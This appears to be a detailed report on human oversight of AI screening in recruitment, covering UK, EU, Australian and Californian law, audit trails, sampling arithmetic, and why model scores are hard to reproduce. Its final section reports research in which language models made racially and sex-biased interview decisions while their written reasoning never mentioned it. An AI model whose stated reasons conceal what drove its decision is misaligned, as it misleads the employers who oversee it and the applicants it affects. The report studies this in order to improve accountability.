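The United Kingdom inherited Article 22 and has now replaced it. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change from a general prohibition to a more permissive system of safeguards, which applies only to decisions made on or after 5 February 2026. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, software may make significant decisions alone, with tighter limits where it uses sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. A decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement".

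An employer that fails this test can usually keep making decisions this way, provided that it tells people about the decision and lets them respond, contest it and have a person intervene. Huq points out that candidates have none of these particular rights if a person was meaningfully involved, even where AI materially influenced the result. The employer therefore has a reason to call its review meaningful, and a rejected candidate may be better off showing that the review was a formality.

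The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, explained its view of the test in draft guidance in March 2026. In *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), it lists five things that a reviewer should do or have:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the authority to change it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
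- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision about a person, before the organisation acts on it. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as involvement. The ICO also rejects ad hoc spot checks, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. By contrast, a personnel manager who reviews an employee's clocking-in records and then issues a warning for lateness has made a human decision, even though software flagged the employee.

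The draft also distinguishes a system's judgement from a rule a person set in advance. A shop that refuses certain payment cards has made that decision itself, and its card reader only applies it. On that reasoning, a tool that rejects nurses without a current registration may only be carrying out the employer's decision, whereas a model that rates the strength of nurses' experience makes its own assessment.

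The ICO's training requirement is harder to apply to a model. Nobody can fully explain to a reviewer why it scored a CV at 6, so "understanding the logic" can only mean knowing what the model was instructed to do, what it reads and which mistakes it tends to make. A panel could learn this in an afternoon from examples of wrong scores, but many panels probably receive no such training.

In *What is ADM?* (2026), the ICO warns that an organisation that misidentifies the decision may look for human involvement at the wrong point. For example, an employer might cite its careful interviews when an applicant was rejected before the interview stage. On the same page, the ICO says that using generative AI to summarise a meeting is unlikely in most cases to have a significant effect on anyone. A summary of a job interview is more likely to have such an effect, especially if the hiring manager reads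 nothing else.

None of this is final. In *AI and recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe expected finished guidance during 2026, followed by a code of practice that the ICO is legally required to write. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that the ICO was still collecting material for the code in the autumn. The ICO's impact assessment of May 2026 cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently (ICO, 2026).

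### Article 14: an overseer who could step in

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which will apply to recruitment tools from December 2027, concerns the design of a system more than any particular decision. Providers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it goes wrong, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

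The article requires only that the overseer be able to do these things. A provider could satisfy it with a clear display, honest instructions and a button for overriding each score, even if a customer's staff never pressed the button. Article 26 partly fills this gap by requiring deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. "Support" could reasonably include enough time to read a file, although the act doesn't say so.

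When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 of the EU AI Act generally requires two competent people to verify each match separately before anyone acts on it. But it requires nothing similar for a system that rejects job applicants. An employer can therefore buy a tool that complies fully with Article 14 and still use it to make decisions that are solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR.

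### Australia's sampling rule

The Australian Public Service Commission's *Principles for agency use of AI in Recruitment*, issued in April 2026, bind federal agencies and any recruitment firms they hire. AI tools "must not make the final decision", which remains the responsibility of the selection panel and the delegate (the appointing authority). The delegate must be satisfied that the process fairly compared the candidates. The commission encourages agencies to start small, for example by using AI to take interview notes or write a first draft of the selection report. However, Surati's interviews with recruiters suggest that drafting a report is not trivial.

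Agencies may also use AI for shortlisting if the panel either moderates the results or reviews a random sample of applications. This compromise is practical because it keeps most of the time saved. But it conflicts with the British draft, under which checking some files does nothing for applicants whose files nobody reads. The table shows how four ways of handling the 400 applications would probably fare. It omits Article 14, which depends on the tool, not on how the panel uses it.

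| What people do | English public law (public bodies only) | GDPR Article 22 | UK draft guidance | Australian principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the model's choices without opening a file | Unlawful | All 400 decisions automated | All 400 automated, so safeguards for everyone | Breach |
| Read the 40 shortlisted files only | Open to challenge over the 360 | 360 rejections automated | Safeguards for 360 people | Breach |
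| Read the 40, and sample 59 of the 360 | Easier to defend if the sample supports the model | 301 rejections automated | Safeguards for 301 people | Acceptable |
| Read all 400, with power to depart from the scores | Lawful | Human decisions | Human decisions, if readers know the tool's limits | Acceptable |

The commission says only that the sample should be "sufficiently robust" to give the panel and the delegate assurance. If a panel reads a random sample of 59 files from a very large pile of rejections and finds no mistakes, it can be 95% confident that under 5% of the rejections were mistaken. This is because, if 5% were mistaken, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.95^59, or 4.8%. At ten minutes a file, reading the sample takes just under ten hours.

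The statement is much less reassuring in the example. It is correct, because the model wrongly rejected three of the 360 people, or 0.8%, which is far below 5%. But the chance that a sample of 59 misses all three is 301/360 × 300/359 × 299/358, or about 58%, so the panel would find at least one only 42% of the time. To raise that to 95%, it would have to read 227 of the 360 files, which would take almost 38 of the 60 hours the model was supposed to save.

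A limit of 5% is also a poor standard when almost everyone in the rejected pile is unsuitable. An error rate just under 5% would allow 17 wrong rejections. The shortlist contains the same number of suitable people, so the model could have rejected half of all the suitable applicants and still be within the limit. Sampling suits large recruiters better, because the number of files needed depends on the error rate and hardly at all on the size of the pile. A sample of 299 files with no wrong rejections supports a limit of 1% for 20,000 rejections or for 200,000, although 1% of 20,000 is still 200 people.

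These figures also assume that the panel recognises every mistake it reads. If it recognises only 30%, the rate in an earlier example, its chance of finding any of the three lost candidates falls from 42% to 14%. And if 5% of the decisions in a large pile were wrong, such a panel would find no mistakes in its sample 41% of the time. The commission may make this worse by asking panels to review the sample "to ensure they support the outcome reached by the AI tool", because a panel that expects to agree with the tool is likely to do so. It would be better to mix rejected and shortlisted files together, hide the results and ask the panel to grade them all. The principles also don't cover what should happen if the panel finds a mistake. One error in 59 suggests about six in the whole pile, so the panel should then probably read much more of it.

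### Testing whether the review is real

If panel members grade each file before the software shows them the model's score, the organisation can see what they contributed. Suppose the panel's grades and the model's would lead to different results for 12 of the 40 shortlisted candidates. If the panel adopts the model's view in all 12 cases, its review has changed nothing, and the organisation should ask why. If the panel keeps its own view in five cases and gives reasons, that is good evidence that it did not treat the score as conclusive, unlike the minister in *Lavender*, who treated his colleague's objection that way. The experiments on judging first suggest that this order also helps people resist bad advice. But it has no effect on the 360 files that nobody opens, and a tired panel member could enter a careless first grade just to reveal the score.

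Planted errors test whether reviewers notice mistakes. Airports have long used software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether screeners spot them. Accurately measuring how many errors reviewers catch takes hundreds of planted files, but ten may be enough to expose rubber-stamping. Reviewers who catch half of the errors would miss all ten less than once in 1,000 tests, and even those who catch only 30% would do so about 3% of the time. The planted files should be invented applications, so that no real candidate is put at a disadvantage. Reviewers who know about the tests may work more carefully, but that isn't a problem if the tests are permanent.

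An organisation can also test the model directly for false rejections. The three lost candidates make up only 0.8% of the rejected pile, so someone who reads 59 rejected files has a 42% chance of finding a mistake. But the model wrongly rejects 15% of suitable applicants, so if someone gives it 20 applications known to be suitable, there is a 96% chance that it rejects at least one. The test takes the panel almost no time. Tidy invented CVs may be easier to score than those of the people a model tends to miss, so the test set should include past applications from people with unusual careers who went on to do the job well.

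Even if a model does well on this test, its 360 rejections are not human decisions unless someone considers each file, and a quick look may not be enough. At one minute a file, the 360 would take six hours. Participants in Wilson's experiment had slightly less than a minute for each CV, and they usually followed biased recommendations. In Britain, an employer that does not have time to read the files properly can lawfully accept that its software rejected these people and give them the safeguards. In the EU, it would first need one of the exceptions in Article 22, and for 400 applications it may not have one.

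## What should the record of a recommendation contain?

A panel can prove that it graded candidates before seeing the model's scores only if someone kept the original grades and recorded when each was given. A court or an ombudsman would also need to know the model's inputs and outputs. An audit trail is a protected, time-ordered record of what the model and the people did. The law already requires employers to keep parts of one, but the requirements vary by jurisdiction. The EU will require them to keep logs for at least six months but specifies little about what the logs must contain, while California requires them to keep nearly everything for four years.

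### Logs, selection files and how long to keep them

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include most recruitment tools, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (*Article 12*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The logs are meant to help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and to monitor it once customers use it. The article lists required contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Those systems must log when each use began and ended, the database they searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified it. A recruitment tool's log that gives only the time, the file number and the score might therefore satisfy a regulator, even if nobody could tell from it who had reviewed a rejection.

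Article 19 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 puts the same duty on deployers. If an applicant learns seven months after a rejection that a model scored the application, the provider and the employer may both have deleted the log. Six months is hardly suitable when an employer knows that claims can arrive later, but the act doesn't specify a longer period. According to datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*, providers must also explain to deployers how to collect, store and interpret the logs.

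None of these duties applies to recruitment tools until 2 December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them but did not change the wording of the three articles.

Such logs cover the software but omit much of what people do. The act separately requires deployers to assign competent people to oversee the system. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that many teams think an organisation chart will prove they have done this. Better evidence would name the reviewer and state what that person may decide, when they should intervene and whom they should then alert.

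The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025), in force since 1 October 2025, requires employers to keep applications, selection criteria and "automated-decision system data" for four years instead of two. The period runs from the date of the record or of the personnel decision, whichever is later. The data include the system's inputs and outputs, and anything the employer or supplier used to customise it. An employer that edits its instructions to the model during a vacancy would probably have to keep every version.

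Tools that only help a person decide fall under the same rules. Data Protection Report's *California's anti-employment discrimination regulations now include AI, expand retention requirements* (2025) gives the example of a program that flags applicants without a bachelor's degree for someone to review. Spreadsheets and word processors are exempt unless they make the decision. A recruiter who pastes CVs into a chatbot and asks for a ranking is using software to evaluate and recommend applicants, so the employer probably has to keep the conversation, even if it is in the recruiter's personal account.

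Employers in California also have a reason to keep their test results. If an applicant alleges discrimination, the quality and date of any bias testing are relevant evidence, as is the employer's response to the results. An employer that tested its tool and threw away the results may be little better off than one that never tested.

Testing for bias requires data on applicants' groups, and California employers must hold data on each applicant's race, sex and national origin. If they collect it on a form, the form must be separate or detachable from the application. The list does not include age, and the lack of ages in the data is one of the weak points in the case against Workday. Employers may keep statistical summaries instead of the original forms, but nobody could later use a summary to check whether the model had scored one group lower unless the summary gave scores by group.

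Public bodies had to keep selection files long before they used language models. The US federal regulation *Agency promotion programs* (eCFR) requires agencies to keep a record of each promotion "sufficient to allow reconstruction of the promotion action", including how they rated and ranked the candidates. Agencies may destroy the record after two years, or sooner if the Office of Personnel Management has formally evaluated the programme, provided the time limit for grievances has passed. An employee can bring a grievance about how the agency identified and ranked candidates, but not simply because it chose someone else from a properly ranked group. If a model did the ranking, its instructions and output would be the main evidence.

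"Sufficient to allow reconstruction" is a better standard than a short list of fields or an order to keep everything, because anyone can test it. An agency, for example, can give the file to a colleague who took no part in the promotion and ask them what happened.

### How an audit trail works

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a way to make such reconstruction routine. In one of its examples, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. When the customer complains months later, the bank has to find out which version of the model was running, what instructions it had and who approved it. The answers are scattered among configuration files, engineers' tools and emails. An employer investigating a rejection could easily face the same problem.

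Their trail covers the model's whole life, from the selection of its training data to its use and any incidents. Software automatically records technical events, such as a change to the instruction or the installation of a new version, and people add approvals, waivers and attestations. In recruitment, a personnel director might approve a screening tool, or waive the bias test until 1 April because a vacancy is urgent. A supplier might attest that it did not train the tool on the employer's past applicants. Each entry that people add names the person who decided and gives the reason, the scope and any conditions. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement started using its GPT-4 CV screener before it had finished testing the tool, and a waiver would have identified the official who allowed that.

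The system has three layers. In the capture layer, small programs attached to the existing software send an entry whenever something relevant happens. The storage layer adds each entry to the end of the audit trail and never edits earlier ones. In the third layer, auditors can filter the entries by model or date, compare two versions of a system, check the trail for tampering and export part of it as evidence.

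The check for tampering depends on a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of text and that serves as its digital fingerprint. The software calculates each entry's hash from the entry itself and the previous entry's hash. If H is the calculation and *e*ₙ is the *n*th entry, then

*h*ₙ = H(*e*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

A toy version shows why this exposes changes. The starting value is 20. To get each fingerprint, multiply the previous value by 3, add the new score and keep the last two digits. Suppose the log contains scores of 68, 74 and 51, and someone later changes the first to 72.

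| Entry | Original score | Fingerprint in the log | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | 3 × 20 + 68 = 128, so 28 | 32 |
| 2 | 74 | 3 × 28 + 74 = 158, so 58 | 70 |
| 3 | 51 | 3 × 58 + 51 = 225, so 25 | 61 |

An auditor who repeats the sums gets 32 for the first entry but finds 28 in the log, and so knows that something is wrong. If the forger changes the 28 to 32, the second entry no longer fits, and correcting that entry breaks the third. This example has only 100 possible fingerprints, so a forger could easily find a different entry with the same one. Ojewale and colleagues use a standard method called SHA-256, which produces a 64-character code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one.

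A simple hash chain can't prove that nobody has altered or truncated the trail, although Ojewale and colleagues write that auditors can use it to confirm this. Someone who controls the whole log can change an entry and recalculate every later hash within seconds, or delete the last ten entries and leave a shorter chain that still passes the check. The paper also suggests digital signatures and outside timestamping services, which deal with most of this problem. A simpler alternative is to send the latest hash to an outsider, such as the employer's auditor, when the vacancy closes. The outsider learns nothing useful about the applicants from the hash, but the employer can no longer rewrite earlier entries without being found out.

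Even a perfect chain protects only what people put in it. It can't be used to detect a false reason, or a ranking that a recruiter obtained from a chatbot outside the official system. A trail also shows the order of events without proving that one caused another, as the researchers acknowledge. They built a small working version in Python, but they have not yet studied whether auditors can use such trails or whether officials behave differently when they know a trail exists.

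### A record for one rejected applicant

The standard fields in Ojewale's design identify the model, the data, the installation and the person or program behind each entry. None identifies the applicant, but each sector can add its own fields. The table below includes such fields for an invented case. A city receives 400 applications for the post of procurement manager and shortlists 40 people. The pass mark is 70, and a panel member also reads the 50 rejected files that scored 62 or more. Applicant 217 scored 68.

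| Field | Entry for applicant 217 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and author | Five criteria, with the name of the panel chair, who approved them on 2 March. The third is "has managed a budget of over €1 million" | Who decided what the job required? |
| Model and version | The product's release number, and the name and dated version of the model inside it | Which software produced the score, and did it change during the vacancy? |
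| Settings | One run, always taking the most likely token. Pass mark 70 | Could chance or a small change in the pass mark have decided the result? |
| Full instructions | The supplier's standing text and the personnel office's additions of 3 March | What did people ask the model to do? |
| Documents supplied | The CV as the applicant sent it (three pages) and the text that reached the model (two pages) | Did the model receive the whole application? |
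| Raw output | "68. Meets four criteria. No evidence of budget responsibility." | What did the model recommend before anyone edited or shortened it? |
| Prior score | The panel member read the original CV and entered 74 at 10:02 on 16 March | What did a person think without the model's advice? |
| Who saw the output, and when | The same panel member, at 10:03 | Whom could the recommendation have influenced? |
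| Decision | The panel member lowered the 74 to 68 at 10:04, so the applicant missed the shortlist | Did the person follow the model or override it? |
| Reason | "Agree with AI, no budget experience" | Why did the person follow it? |
| Sign-off | The head of personnel approved all 360 rejections together on 20 March and opened none of the files | Who answers for the result, and how much had they seen? |

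Suppose the applicant complains that she has managed a budget of €2.3 million, as the third page of her CV shows. A reviewer compares the two versions of the CV and finds that the model never received the third page. Its comment fairly described the two pages it received. The fault was in the software that converts files into text, so a better instruction to the model would not have helped.

The panel member made a different mistake. He had read all three pages and thought the applicant good enough to shortlist, but he changed his decision within about a minute of seeing the model's score. His reason repeats the model's comment and contradicts a page he had just read. The timing doesn't prove that the model changed his mind, but he would need a good explanation for what else did. The reviewer should therefore ask the supplier and the panel member different questions, and ask the head of personnel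 why nobody checked the rejections before approving them.

Without some of these fields, the reviewer could easily have blamed the wrong party. If the city had kept only the original CV, the model would appear to have misread it. If it had kept the final score of 68 without the earlier 74, the panel member would appear to have agreed with the model independently. An employer that stored only "68, rejected, approved" would have no evidence of either mistake.

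The record also helps other applicants. Once the reviewer knows that the conversion software can lose a page, they can search all 400 applicants' files for page counts that changed during conversion, which would take a few minutes. The criteria, model version, settings and instructions are the same for everyone, so the city can store them once for the whole vacancy. If the supplier updates the model halfway through, the city needs to add a second entry and link each applicant's file to the right one. These details may also let someone rerun the assessment, though not always with the same result.

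Nobody read the files of the other 310 rejected applicants, so their records contain no prior score or reason. The city should leave those fields blank and state that nobody opened the file. Putting a standard sentence such as "does not meet the criteria" in all 310 records would falsely suggest that a person had considered the applicants. If the panel samples some of these files, as the Australian principles allow, it should record how it drew the sample, since a hand-picked sample is not random.

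### Why an agreement rate is not enough

An organisation that keeps only recommendations and final decisions can calculate how often they match, but a high agreement rate may mean either that the model is good or that the panel approves whatever it sees. In the invented figures below, four panels each review 1,000 recommendations and agree with 950. The attentive panels look for mistakes, while the inattentive ones change 50 at random.

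| Panel and model | Model's errors | Errors the panel corrects | Correct recommendations it overturns | Agreement | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive panel, good model | 60 | 40 | 10 | 95% | 30 |
| Inattentive panel, good model | 60 | 3 | 47 | 95% | 104 |
| Attentive panel, poor model | 200 | 45 | 5 | 95% | 160 |
| Inattentive panel, poor model | 200 | 10 | 40 | 95% | 230 |

The last panel has the same agreement rate as the first but leaves nearly eight times as many errors. The known agreement rate equals 1 − *ec* − (1 − *e*)*w*, which has three unknowns. As before, *e* is the model's error rate, *c* is the share of wrong recommendations that the panel overturns, and *w* is the share of correct recommendations that it overturns.

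High agreement between a model and a panel also means less when most applicants are rejected, because the two would often agree by chance. If each rejected nine applicants in ten at random, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). An agreement rate of 95% is then 13 points above chance, out of a possible 18.

The panel's prior scores make the figure much more informative. Suppose members' first grades led to the same result as the model's in 780 of 1,000 cases, and their final decisions did so in 950. If nobody moved away from the model's result, members switched to it in 170 of the 220 cases where they had first disagreed. The organisation can read the reasons given for those 170 changes. If most mention something in the file that the member had overlooked, the model is probably working as a useful second reader. If most resemble "agree with AI", the members are probably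 deferring to it.

If the panel's first grades had already matched the model's in 950 cases, the model would be reproducing the panel's judgement, including any prejudice. The agreement between them could not reveal that prejudice. To find out which scores are right, an organisation needs evidence from outside both sets, such as planted errors or the later performance of people it appointed.

### Keeping evidence and deleting personal data

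A full record contains a person's application, a model's opinion of it and an official's first impression, which may be blunt. Most applicants will never work for the organisation. An employer with 5,000 applicants a year that follows California's four-year retention rule will hold such records on about 20,000 people at any time, and anyone who breaks into the system could take them all. In 2024 the privacy think tank CIPL warned that an earlier draft of California's rules covered a great deal of personal information and overlapped with the state's privacy law. Data Protection Report adds that some of the data may be sensitive enough to need extra security.

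European law favours deletion more strongly. The GDPR requires organisations to delete personal data when they no longer need it, and people can ask for deletion sooner. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that data protection law still applies to personal data that organisations process to meet their duties under the AI Act, and that the act's six-month minimum for keeping logs does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise.

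The conflict is limited in practice because the GDPR lets an organisation refuse to delete data that another law requires it to keep or that it needs for a legal claim. An employer can therefore usually justify keeping a rejected applicant's file until the deadline for a discrimination claim has passed, but would struggle to justify keeping everything for ten years in case it proved useful. A company that recruits in both California and Europe through one system will probably need at least two deletion schedules.

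Applicants may also weaken their own case by asking for deletion. An applicant who asks an employer to erase her file the week after a rejection could lose the only proof that the model never received the third page of her application. Before deleting the file, the employer should tell her what evidence she would lose.

Deleting an entry also breaks a hash chain. The usual solution is to keep the CV and the model's output in a separate store and put only their hashes in the chain. The employer can then delete the documents, and the chain still passes the check. Anyone could recover a short entry, such as a score from 0 to 100, by hashing every possible value until one matched. The software should therefore add a long random string to each short entry before hashing it, and delete the string along with the entry.

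The employer should keep the full text of what goes into and comes out of the model until the period for claims ends, because a reviewer may need to read it. Ojewale and colleagues recommend that logs contain as little personal text as possible, and their sample program stores hashes of the inputs and outputs, with at most a short preview. That is sensible for a chatbot that answers thousands of routine questions, but someone reviewing an appointment could not recover missing text from its hash. The employer can keep the criteria, instructions and test results for longer, since they need not contain anything about individual applicants.

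The trail also records how panel members work, down to the minute. A manager could use it to find the slowest reader and tell them to hurry, which would make the review worse. Ojewale and colleagues warn against using logs for surveillance of staff and want every inspection of the trail to be logged too.

### Trade secrets, workload and reasons for the file

The full instructions are probably the hardest field to fill in the applicant's record. A supplier may regard its standing instructions as a trade secret, and may not want to reveal which company's model it uses. California's regulators considered making suppliers keep records as well, but Littler's *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations* reports that the final rules dropped this duty for anyone who merely sells or provides a tool. A supplier that takes over part of the hiring may still have the duty, because the rules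 treat an employer's agent as an employer. For other suppliers, record-keeping depends on the contract. Data Protection Report advises employers to require suppliers to retain the data or return them.

The supplier can use a hash here too, giving the employer the hash of its instructions on the day it installs them and keeping the text to itself. If a court later orders the supplier to produce the instructions, anyone can check them against the hash. Ojewale and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, in which a company publishes a signed reference to a record that it doesn't share. This protects secrets well, but the employer has only the hash if the supplier closes down or loses the text. An employer could ask the supplier to leave a sealed copy with a third party.

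The EU's 2026 amendments specify that when an employer becomes a provider by turning a general chatbot into a hiring tool, the original supplier must give it technical documentation, information about known faults and access for testing. But a supplier can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system, and suppliers of general chatbots have a strong incentive to include that statement in their terms.

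The workload is modest if software fills in most of the fields. In the city's case, people have to enter a prior score, a decision and a reason for each of the 90 files they read, which takes three hours at two minutes a file. Not reading the other applications saves the city 60 hours, minus about eight for reading the 50 near misses. Setting up the system costs more. Data Protection Report suggests that some smaller organisations may decide that the tools aren't worth the expense of keeping all the data, which may well be right for an employer that fills two posts a year.

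It would be better to require a reason whenever the panel member's first score and the model's lead to different results, whichever of them prevails. Many organisations will be tempted to require one only when someone overrides the model. Disagreeing would then take two minutes longer than agreeing, which gives a tired panel member an incentive to agree. The regulations on judicial appointments in England and Wales have the same imbalance. If the two scores led to different results in 20 of the city's 90 files, writing the reasons would take 40 minutes in total.

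People who know that a court may read their reasons sometimes choose safe phrases, leave out what really decided the matter, or ask a language model to write a paragraph that sounds thoughtful. Requiring longer reasons gives little protection, because a model can produce them in seconds. A more useful rule is that each reason must point to something in the application, such as "page 3 lists a €2.3 million budget", which takes a few seconds to write and which anyone can check. Under this rule, the panel member would also have had to go back to page 3 before he lowered the score.

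## Can a recommendation be reproduced and explained afterwards?

The reviewer found the fault in applicant 217's case because the record showed that a page of her CV was missing. Many rejections leave no such clue. Suppose the same city also rejected applicant 305, who scored 61. The pass mark was 70, so nobody read her file. The model received her whole CV and commented "limited evidence of strategic procurement". She suspects that her degree from a university in Lagos counted against her. The log contains every word that went into the model and every word that came out, but it doesn't show which of those words lowered her score.

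The reviewer could run the candidate's CV through the model again or prompt it to explain the recommendation, but neither gives as firm an answer as one might expect.

### Why the same CV can get a different score

Some of the variation is deliberate. Software often draws each token at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance matters. If the model gives token *i* a raw score *z*ᵢ, the token's probability at temperature *T* is

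P(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

In the first example of a model's scoring, the probabilities were 0.5 for a score of 7, 0.3 for 8 and 0.2 for 6. If the temperature was 1, lowering it to 0.5 raises the probability of 7 to 0.66, and at a temperature of zero the software always prints 7.

Even at temperature zero, a model often gives different results when the same request is repeated. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which engineers gave the model Qwen3-235B the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

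The cause is rounding. On a machine that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Suppliers process many customers' requests together in a batch, and the software may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. An applicant's result can therefore depend very slightly on how many other people were using the service at that moment. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* adds that the number and type of chips also matter. It found the problem was worst in models that write out their reasoning first, because a tiny early difference can lead to a different line of argument.

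Such differences seldom matter when one token is much more probable than the rest. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found a negligible effect on probabilities near 0 or 1 and a significant one between 0.2 and 0.8. A candidate is therefore much more likely to be affected if the model gives "interview" a probability of 50% than if it gives 99%. Many scores will hardly change, as Hoffmann and colleagues found with freelancers.

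Engineers can remove this source of variation. Thinking Machines rewrote the arithmetic so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. An employer that runs a model on its own machines could accept that delay, but an employer that uses a commercial service can have the fix only if the supplier offers it.

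Deployers are also losing control of the temperature. OpenAI's GPT-5 does not let users set it, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025). Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the setting as removed from the October 2026 version of its interface, which returns an error if a customer tries to use it. Other models accept the setting but ignore it. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* say this about Gemini 3.6 Flash, and *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models sitting an economics exam, found the same with DeepSeek's R1. Its author sent R1 the same question twice at temperature zero, and the two pieces of reasoning differed in length by about 13%. The city's log for applicant 217 recorded that the software always took the most likely token. With a model that ignores the setting, that entry would be false even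 though the person who wrote it had set the temperature to zero.

### Versions that change or disappear

A rerun also needs the same model. Suppliers normally sell access to named versions, and customers assume that a named version doesn't change. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* by monitoring 189 model services from ten companies every hour for more than four months. They sent each service the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens, and looked for lasting shifts in those probabilities.

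The researchers found 37 suspected changes. Two of the companies they contacted said they could not share details, and one added that it makes changes regularly. All but three of the suspected changes affected open-weight models, which anyone can download but many customers rent from a hosting company. They found none in the 19 OpenAI services they tracked. Their method can't distinguish a new model from a change of chips, and it works only with services that reveal probabilities, about a quarter of those they tried. But hourly checks of one service would cost about 14 cents a year, so an employer could easily afford to run them throughout a vacancy.

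Suppliers' policies vary. The table shows them as of early December 2026, based on Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, its list of retired models, and the developer pages of Google and OpenAI.

| Supplier | Does a named version stay fixed? | Notice before withdrawal | What happens to a later rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model does, but the routing, safety filters and sampling software around it can change | At least 60 days | The request fails; Anthropic keeps the old model but does not currently offer access to it |
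| Google | Not always: requests for some older versions now go to newer ones | 11 days for one preview model, over three months for Gemini 2.0 Flash | A different model answers, or the request fails |
| OpenAI | It sells dated versions, such as GPT-5 of 7 August 2025 | Normally six months, three for specialised versions, as little as two weeks for previews | The request fails, unless the customer can arrange dedicated capacity |

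Automatic replacement of a model causes the most difficulty for a reviewer. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, and on 8 October it began sending requests for that version to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Someone who reruns a September application under the exact model name in the log will get a score from the newer model and may not notice. An outside reviewer may also lack access that the employer still has, because since September Google has limited its Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had already used them. According to Google Cloud's *model versions*, new access to a model on that service ends a month before the model is retired, and nobody can use it after retirement.

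A complaint can easily outlast the model that made the recommendation. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, 16 months after the date of that version, while California requires employers to keep their records for four years. For most of those four years, an employer might have a perfect record of a score that nobody can reproduce. OpenAI is also due to close a feature for storing reusable instructions on 30 November 2026, so an employer that kept the only copy of its instructions there could lose part of the record too.

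An employer can avoid this dependence by keeping its own copy of an open-weight model, along with the software that runs it and a record of the chips it runs on. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a paper on planning software, repeated its tests on such a model to separate effects caused by the supplier from real ones. Chauvin's results show that renting the same model from a hosting company isn't enough. Few small employers could maintain their own copy, but a company that sells a finished screening product could.

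### What a model's stated reasons can leave out

A stated reason is faithful if it describes what led the model to its answer, and a reason can be true without being faithful. For example, Applicant 305's CV may well contain limited evidence of strategic procurement, but so may the CVs of several people on the shortlist.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés from information technology workers, changed the signs of race and sex, and asked whether to interview each candidate. All the instructions included a warning against bias. In a simple test, the models treated the groups almost alike. When the researchers added realistic details, such as Meta's description of its company culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points,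 favouring Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

The researchers then examined the reasoning that the models had written before their decisions. For three commercial models, they searched it for keywords and had GPT-4o read it. They looked only at conditions in which the decisions were clearly biased, yet neither method found any mention of race or gender. Claude Sonnet 4 was a harder test because earlier work had suggested that models trained to reason explain their decisions more faithfully. It recommended interviews for Black candidates and for women 10 or 11 percentage points more often. Its decision on 63 résumés changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, but its reasoning never acknowledged this.

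Some of those 63 decisions may have changed by chance, in which case there was nothing to acknowledge. But random changes would favour each group about equally, so they can't explain a gap of 10 points. Karvonen and Marks suggest that faithfulness depends on the task. When a model needs its written steps to solve a hard problem, those steps are more likely to show what led to the answer, but it can easily write a plausible case for or against most CVs. If that is right, a reviewer can put more trust in a model's working when it adds up years of experience than when it assesses "strategic" ability.

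Castleman et al. and Hoffmann et al. recorded some explanations, such as "better formatting", that also look unfaithful, although neither study set out to test this. All these models are now old. Newer ones may disclose more, but an employer would have to test its own system to find out.

Asking for reasons can also change the decision. With Meta's description in the instructions, three commercial models favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gap disappeared when they had to reason first, but returned when they were also told to accept only the top 10%. If the city originally asked only for a score, a reviewer who adds "explain your reasoning" is testing a different process from the one that rejected the applicant.

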